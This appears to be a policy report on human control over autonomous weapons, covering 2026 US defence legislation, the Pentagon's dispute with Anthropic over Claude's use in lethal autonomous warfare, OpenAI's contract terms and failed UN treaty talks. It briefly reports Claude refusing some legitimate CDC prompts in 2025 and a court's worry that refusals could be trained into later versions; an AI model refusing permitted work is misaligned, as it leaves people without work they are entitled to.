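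The committee also incorporated parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the proposal's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. The committee's wording requires designs that enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Like Hicks's assurance, this phrase could cover a commander who sends out a drone and never sees what it attacks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

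Under the committee's draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A legal duty to test realistically won't achieve much if the office has too few people to run the tests.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House provision that addresses a different gap. It would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, including systems that help develop targets. This would cover software like Maven, which can influence an attack long before anyone chooses a weapon.

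By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging legislators that month to include strong limits on military AI.

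*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December. Both chambers have to pass the text and the president has to sign it before it becomes law. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has no section heading under procurement or research and testing that mentions human judgement. The Senate committee's provisions may still have survived, because the previous year's act put an important AI provision much further back. Until the law is in force, the Senate committee's wording is evidence of what some senators want but does not bind the Pentagon.

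### A new command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced another change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027. The memo's milestones include no change to who approves autonomous weapons.

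The command could still affect who supervises the drones. The Pentagon wants Congress to let it buy equipment and act partly like a military service. If Congress does not, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The directive makes the services and Special Operations Command responsible for designing and testing weapons and certifying their operators, and makes combatant commanders responsible for using weapons only as approved. If the new command took on both roles, the same four-star officer could be under pressure to field drones quickly while also being responsible for certifying that their operators were ready. The senior reviews would then be the main check from outside the command, and they would not apply to drones the Pentagon had classified as exempt.

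## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides when AI may run a weapon

Directive 3000.09 leaves the Pentagon to decide how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs. In 2026 one of the Pentagon's suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, refused to let it use Anthropic's large language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to exclude the company from federal work. A large language model is software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can then write, analyse documents and carry out tasks on a computer.

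### From a contract term to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

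That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security,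 while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei a draft contract and said they were "very close".

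### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. The older one covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

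The second law, from 2018, is broader. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend that designation in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts and warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

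The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating against public criticism, while the appeals court majority in Washington found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels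 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon.

### A claim about today's models

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and said the Pentagon had not accepted. In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, he said the weapons limit was due to unreliability and the surveillance limit to fundamental rights.

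Better models could overcome this objection, but not Article 36's demand that a person decide on each attack.

Anthropic's position was only partly technical. Amodei also wrote that these weapons need proper oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today", so a more accurate model might not satisfy him. The company told Lin's court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei's statement names no error rate at which Anthropic would lift the limit, so the Pentagon had no target to test against.

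The limit may also have been narrower than it sounds, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone wingman is autonomous if it picks its own targets, even if a pilot is watching and can stop it. Such a drone is arguably not fully autonomous under Amodei's definition.

### The case against a supplier's veto

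The Pentagon's central argument is about who is accountable for the use of force. Officials answer to the president and Congress, and commanders can face trial for unlawful attacks, whereas a software company answers mainly to its owners and customers. If every supplier could add conditions, a commander planning a lawful attack would have to check the private policies of the companies that made the radar, the missile and the software. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

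The strength of this argument depends on what the supplier can do. A company that could switch off a model during a mission would hold a veto. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael's risk assessment had warned of such a shutdown, but the government stopped relying on that claim.

Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, the idea was a bad one, because a Patriot crew with a minute to decide can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

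A limit agreed in advance is much less like a veto. The commander knows about it before the mission and can plan to use something else, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the Pentagon can switch only if another supplier exists. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that Anthropic had until recently been the only AI company approved for classified military use. During that time, its refusal could keep a capability from the armed forces altogether. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to find more suppliers, as it did, but a weaker reason to tell contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

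The majority in Washington was also concerned that Anthropic could build a refusal into the next version of Claude. The company shapes the model's behaviour when it trains each version, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A similar problem had occurred by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. Still, a refusal that first appeared in combat could get people killed. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it, so it does not have to accept a model that fails.

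### Who can judge whether the model is reliable

Anthropic replied to the Pentagon that it knew its own product. In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave". A developer knows how its model was trained and has seen it fail at thousands of tasks. A manufacturer is usually right to refuse to sell its product for a use it believes is unsafe, even if that use is legal.

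But Anthropic knows little about the military side. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that its own monitoring software records there. The Pentagon knows its missions, sensors and likely enemies, and it works with cloud providers to test each version of Claude on prompts that imitate real uses.

A simple formula shows why both kinds of knowledge matter. If $w_s$ is the share of encounters that are of type $s$, and $e_s$ is the model's error rate in them, its overall error rate is

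$$E=\sum_s w_s\,e_s.$$

Suppose a model chooses the wrong target in 0.1 per cent of ordinary encounters and 10 per cent of unusual ones. If 1 per cent of encounters are unusual, it errs about 0.2 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent are unusual, as they might be against an enemy trying to confuse it, it errs about 2.1 per cent of the time. The developer may have a better idea of which situations cause errors, and the military may have a better idea of how often those situations will arise, so neither can work out the overall error rate alone.

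Neither Amodei's statement nor Lin's order reports a test of Claude choosing targets. According to the order, Anthropic based its view on Claude's training and testing, but neither document gives results that an outsider could check. The Pentagon offered even less evidence, because it argued that the decision was its own, not that Claude was ready. Some of its arguments suggest that Claude was not ready, since an unpredictable model is a poor choice for selecting targets, whoever trained it. Michael's assessment described Claude as a "black box" that might hide biases. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, summed up the Pentagon's concern as "The model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

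The word "lawful" doesn't settle the matter either, because a use can be lawful even if a careful engineer would advise against it. The law of war sets no maximum error rate for software, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive's testing rules.

The two sides' better arguments are compatible, because a developer can decline to supply a model for weapons and the Pentagon's testers can reject one that a developer wants to sell. A model should be used in a weapon only if both approve, since each knows things the other doesn't. The drawback is that a cautious or publicity-minded company may withhold a model that would have made fewer mistakes than the people or software used instead. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by accepting joint tests, and Anthropic could do so by stating in advance what result would change its mind.

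### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the company's "red lines". The contract wording OpenAI published is weaker. It permits "all lawful purposes" and rules out independent control of autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

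That condition does not add a requirement for human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every engagement, so if officials approved a drone that chose its own targets, the clause would not obviously stop an OpenAI model from choosing them. The contract also requires rigorous testing, but it cites the directive as the source of that requirement, and the directive already applied.

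OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and US contract law that this appears to be wrong. The wording gives their conclusion some support. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Trump has since ordered a revision of the directive.

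The more substantial restrictions are technical:

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited, even if policy allows them | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On Pentagon systems, supplied directly or through contractors | Only in the cloud |
| What the supplier can see | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses it | Uses its own filters to check for breaches |
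| How the supplier enforces its limits | By contract only | By contract, filters and cleared staff |

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. A drone would need one to keep fighting when its link is jammed, but while the link worked, a model in a distant data centre could choose targets and send them to the drone. OpenAI says that its cleared staff will be "in the loop", but they are engineers and safety researchers who help run the system, and the published terms don't give them a role in approving attacks.

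According to OpenAI, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more technical power to block a use than Anthropic ever had. Trump's June memorandum may have since reduced that power, because it bars suppliers from altering or disabling deployed AI without the government's approval. The Next Web also mentions classified agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business but doesn't give their terms, so it is unclear whether any of them adds a requirement for human control.

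### Language models and agents that fly

Claude is a language model, a different kind of software from the agents that flew the X-62A and the Gripen E. Developers train a flying agent for one job and can score it in millions of simulated fights. A language model accepts almost any question and can give almost any answer, so testers can cover only a small part of what it might do. In air combat, Claude would more plausibly sort intelligence reports, suggest targets, or turn a commander's sentence into orders for several drones than fly an aircraft itself.

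Amodei's claim about reliability therefore has very little bearing on flying agents. Shield AI and Helsing built theirs for combat and have records of how they perform in it. If either company refused a use because it considered it unsafe, the Pentagon could ask for those records and check them. Likewise, an agent's success in dogfights is no evidence that a language model can tell an airliner from a bomber.

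The argument about vetoes applies almost unchanged to drone wingmen. No air force should buy one that its manufacturer can disable in flight. Manufacturers can still set conditions on what they sell, and Anduril's chief executive did something similar when he said that an operator must make the final call on each target. The problem of new versions also applies, and is more pressing for an agent like Centaur that changes every week.

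Neither company's weapons limits cover what is probably the most immediate use, in which a model recommends a target and a person approves it. Anthropic's terms already allowed Claude to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning. Having a person who could refuse may not prevent mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 had such a person, and the investigation of the Minab strike has raised the same doubt about staff who relied on targeting software. To prevent such mistakes, a supplier would have to set terms for how people check the model's advice, such as how much time they get and what evidence they see.

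## The United Nations talks: human control as international law

Directive 3000.09 and the suppliers' contracts govern only American weapons. A treaty could set one rule for every air force whose government accepted it. Governments have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but in November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate one.

### A convention that needs everyone's consent

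The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention contains general rules, and its five protocols deal with particular weapons. One protocol, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. A government can belong to the convention without accepting every protocol, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the governments that accepted it.

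The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which means that any one of them can block a decision. The advantage is that states with powerful armed forces, including the United States, Russia, China and India, stay in the room and have agreed to whatever comes out of it. The drawback is that a government that wants no new rule only has to keep objecting. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's observation that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A protocol from 2003 deals with clearing up explosives after a war.)

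The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states can't block a resolution, but its resolutions don't bind states. In December 2024 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Russia voted against it, and 15 states abstained.

In 2016 the CCW's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks.

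### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its most precise achievement may be its description of the weapons in question. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had described them as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In a UN transcript from the day of adoption, the chair explained how to read the final version: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

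This differs from the US directive, which looks partly at intended use. A drone wingman able to pick its own targets might not need the senior reviews if the air force always intended a pilot to pick them, but the UN description covers it, as the chair reads it.

Like the directive, the UN description covers a weapon if people have chosen only a category of target for it, such as enemy fighters, but not if they have chosen a particular formation of aircraft for it to attack.

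The rules attached to this description became weaker in the last week. The July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards deleted on the final day, including the words "predictable" and "reliable", a reference to ethics, and a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before a strike. The meeting was closed, and the two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. Smaller delegations reportedly struggled to keep up with the changes.

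The Post relied on documents and three unnamed sources, but public statements support the outline of its account. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and fundamental changes that "a few delegations" made at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control.

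The chair told the same meeting that the remaining measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This is a lower standard than reliability, because an operator can understand that a weapon misidentifies one aircraft in ten.

### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

The report keeps what France described as a double approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. This approach doesn't settle which weapons belong in which group, so governments that support it can still disagree on most of the important questions.

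The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is weapons whose effects people can't predict well enough. The July draft largely met this demand by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon when people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. The ICRC itself regards that rule as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

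The other ban would be new law. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose stored target description represents a person. It gives three reasons. First, wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine would not risk attacking them. Second, police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups and criminals could acquire them. The first is the strongest argument about the machines themselves, because a soldier's status can change in seconds without changing the shape a sensor detects.

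For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on things that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A weapon given its target description in the morning could kill the civilians. The rolling text still contained this limit in December 2025, but the limit had been removed by July.

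### Three standards for the same weapon

The ICRC's 2021 version of meaningful human control is easier to satisfy than the one Article 36 proposed in 2013. Article 36 wanted a person to know why each specific object was a target, whereas the ICRC would let software choose among military objects as long as people had confined the weapon tightly enough.

For several years the UN drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegations argued about what it meant. *Varella (2025), in CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes one such debate in September 2025. A year later, the chair, the United States and Türkiye all spoke of "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate".

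| | Meaningful human control (ICRC) | Human judgement and control (UN drafts) | Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Objects that are military by nature, never people | The same limit on objects in 2025, dropped by July 2026; no ban on targeting people | Any lawful target |
| Area and duration | Limits on both, and use where no civilians are present | At least tight enough to keep the effects lawful | Must fit the commander's intentions |
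| Supervision | Effective supervision by a person | Direct or indirect, as Italy describes it | Not required for every weapon |
| Stopping an attack | A person can step in and switch the weapon off in time | At least what is feasible under the law of war | Procedures to switch functions off, but a weapon without an override can qualify |

The two wordings differ in practice when a drone wingman loses its link. Under the ICRC's version, the drone would have to stop attacking because nobody could intervene. Under the UN wording, a commander could argue that a short time limit had kept the attack under indirect control. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control or rule out autonomous functions, including for "self-protection", within limits a person has already authorised. For a drone such as Türkiye's Kizilelma, self-protection could include shooting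 at a crewed fighter.

National and alliance standards are no more specific. British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles. One of them, like the Pentagon's AI principles, requires people to be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's principles are policy commitments, and like the US directive, they don't specify how much time a supervisor needs or how many errors are too many.

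### What governments want

At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important means of complying with the law of war, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

The United States asked for more work on how existing law applies and for states to voluntarily exchange information about their practice. It praised the agreed passages on human judgement and wanted a group to meet for several years, with subgroups for legal and technical problems. By November, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

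China supported continuing to develop rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. It was more specific in a 2022 working paper, which described the "unacceptable" weapons China would ban as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve through learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a drone that can be switched off.

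India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology or ignoring states' "different security realities". In its statement, the United Kingdom welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

Austria told those who wanted more discussion that further talks would not resolve anything the experts had left open. South Africa also wanted treaty negotiations but, like India and South Korea, did not want them to move to another forum. Panama suggested that if the group was only going to repeat the past ten years' discussions, it should meet for no more than five days.

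Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That count used a looser test, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier two, but there was clearly a majority.

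### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support, and that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, objections had put all the operative parts of the main proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

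The majority then made concessions, changing the protocol to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

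The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. That decision will again require consensus, so any government can block it.

Løvold, who advocates a treaty, blames both Washington and Moscow. By his account, the United States weakened the text earlier in the week, and Russia was the main obstacle on the last night. Much of the negotiation took place behind closed doors, so outsiders can't easily divide the blame. Russia's objections may have spared the United States from having to block a treaty mandate by itself.

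Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. Thöni's view has some merit, because the group may now draft an instrument instead of elements of one. But the states that removed "reliable" from a non-binding report in September have little reason to accept the word in a binding instrument.

The majority could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be stricter but leave out most of the air forces that could soon fly large numbers of armed drone wingmen.

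### Is air combat an easier case?

Many people who oppose autonomous weapons in towns are less worried about their use in the air, where the targets are mostly military aircraft, few civilians are nearby, and there are no buildings to hide in. Ramos, the former Ranger who argued for human judgement, made an exception for high altitude.

The ICRC's proposals partly support this view. Fighters, tanks and warships are all military by nature and usually have people aboard, so the proposed ban on targeting people seems to cover weapons that search for people, but not those that search for crewed machines. On that reading, a drone that chose among enemy fighters could be lawful if its operators had limited where and when it operated and could still stop it.

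However, "military by nature" is a legal category, and radar can't detect it directly. The E-7A radar aircraft, from which an operator authorised the Ghost Bat's missile shot, uses the airframe of Boeing's 737 airliner, but only the E-7A is a military objective by nature. A drone far beyond visual range would have to tell the two apart by their transmissions, route and behaviour, all of which an enemy can imitate and a faulty transponder can confuse. An airliner chartered to carry troops is even harder to classify. It may be a lawful target because of its use, like the ICRC's bus, so under the ICRC's rule a person would have to decide.

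Few civilian aircraft also doesn't mean few civilians. Suppose a weapon on the ground passes 40 civilian trucks with two people in each, and mistakes one truck in 200 for a target. A weapon in the air passes 20 airliners with 200 people in each, and mistakes only one in 10,000. The expected numbers of civilian deaths are

$$40\times\frac{1}{200}\times 2 = 0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 20\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 200 = 0.4.$$

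The airborne weapon is 50 times more accurate and meets half as many vehicles, yet it puts the same number of lives at risk. Each error would endanger many people, but errors would be so rare that they would be hard to find in testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon misidentifies fewer than one airliner in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error.

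The law of war protects friendly aircraft even less. Distinction and proportionality protect civilians, and the law also protects people who are out of the fight, such as an airman who has parachuted from a disabled jet. The Tornado and F/A-18 crews who died in 2003 were in neither group, and hitting one's own side by mistake is generally not a violation. A rule that requires people to limit a weapon's effects "as required by" the law of war would therefore do little to protect crews like them. The deleted requirement for reliability would have done more, because a weapon that often mistakes allies for enemies is unreliable even if its mistakes are lawful.

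Surrender is also hard to recognise in the air. A soldier can raise both hands, but aircrews have no universally accepted signal. If a fighter has turned for home with its wheels down, its pilot may be surrendering, dealing with damage or setting a trap. Human pilots find this hard to judge too, so the difficulty counts against autonomy only if software would do worse.

The claim holds in fewer cases. A mistake is unlikely to kill anyone if the targets are missiles or drones over open sea, in airspace that a government has closed and that contains no friendly aircraft. Air combat may be a harder case than an attack on a tank in the desert if it takes place near an air route, or in a sky like Iraq's in 2003, where there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. The law should therefore depend on who else could be in the area rather than on whether the weapon flies.

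### Is existing law enough?

The Russian argument is strong because the law of war already applies to every attack, whatever software the attacker uses. A commander who sends out a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians breaks the law today, and a treaty that repeated this would add little. The drafters could not agree where in the text human control belonged. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair moved it from the part on existing obligations to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. A treaty would clarify human control if it is already a legal duty, and would have to create that duty if it is not.

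The better argument for new rules is that, under existing law, people using worse equipment have less demanding duties. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, and to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be wrong, but what is feasible depends on their equipment. If an air force buys a drone with a weak radio link and an enemy jams it, the pilot can't cancel the attack and so doesn't break the law by failing to. A specific duty of human control would apply earlier, when the air force orders the drone. It could require a link that resists jamming, or a permission to fire that expires after a minute.

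Defenders of existing law can point to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its member states to review the legality of new weapons. Neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined it, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Türkiye said in September that it would carry out legal reviews only according to its own obligations. Reviewers also consider whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, so a drone with a poor link could pass because it would be lawful to use over an empty sea.

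Specific rules also risk becoming outdated, because technology changes quickly and a treaty is hard to amend. Switzerland was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. A short binding section might require people to limit a weapon's targets, area and time and to be able to stop it, with an exception for missile defence. Non-binding guidance, which states could revise more easily, would cover displays, training and tests.

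American policy shows that such duties are workable. Tan notes that several provisions deleted in September resemble ones in the Pentagon's directive. The US government seems to object less to the content than to being bound by it. That objection is understandable from a government that is revising the directive, but it also gives other governments a good reason to want the content in a treaty.

### Checking a rule that lies in software

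Inspectors can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a pilot's approval, because the same aircraft may have one setting that requires approval and another that doesn't. A crew can change the setting in seconds, and a developer can add a new one in an update. A rule requiring approval is therefore harder to verify than a limit on missiles or silos, which inspectors can count and measure. The UN text defines weapons by capability, which prevents a government from relying on its good intentions but gives inspectors even more to look for.

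Inspectors could learn little from reading the code of an agent that learned its tactics about what it would do in a given fight, so they would have to test it. They would also need proof that the version they tested was the one in the aircraft. Governments are unlikely to give them the access they need. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, and few air forces would show a rival how their drones choose targets.

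Records of each attack are a more promising basis. A drone could log who approved a shot, when, and what information that person had. If one attack in ten lacked the required approval, an inspector who examined 29 randomly chosen records would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack, since $1-0.9^{29}\approx 0.95$. This assumes that the records are complete and genuine. Tamper-resistant recorders could make forgery harder, but a government could still withhold the records of its worst mistakes, and records stored on a drone may be lost if an enemy shoots it down.

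A treaty can be useful even when compliance is hard to verify. The rule that armies must spare civilians shapes their training, legal advice and trials, although nobody inspects them in advance to check that they will follow it. A treaty on human control could work the same way within states that took it seriously. It would do much less to reassure an air force that suspected its rival of cheating. If its commanders believed that enemy drones were firing without waiting for approval, they would be under pressure to let their own drones do the same, and they would have no quick way to check whether their suspicion was correct.
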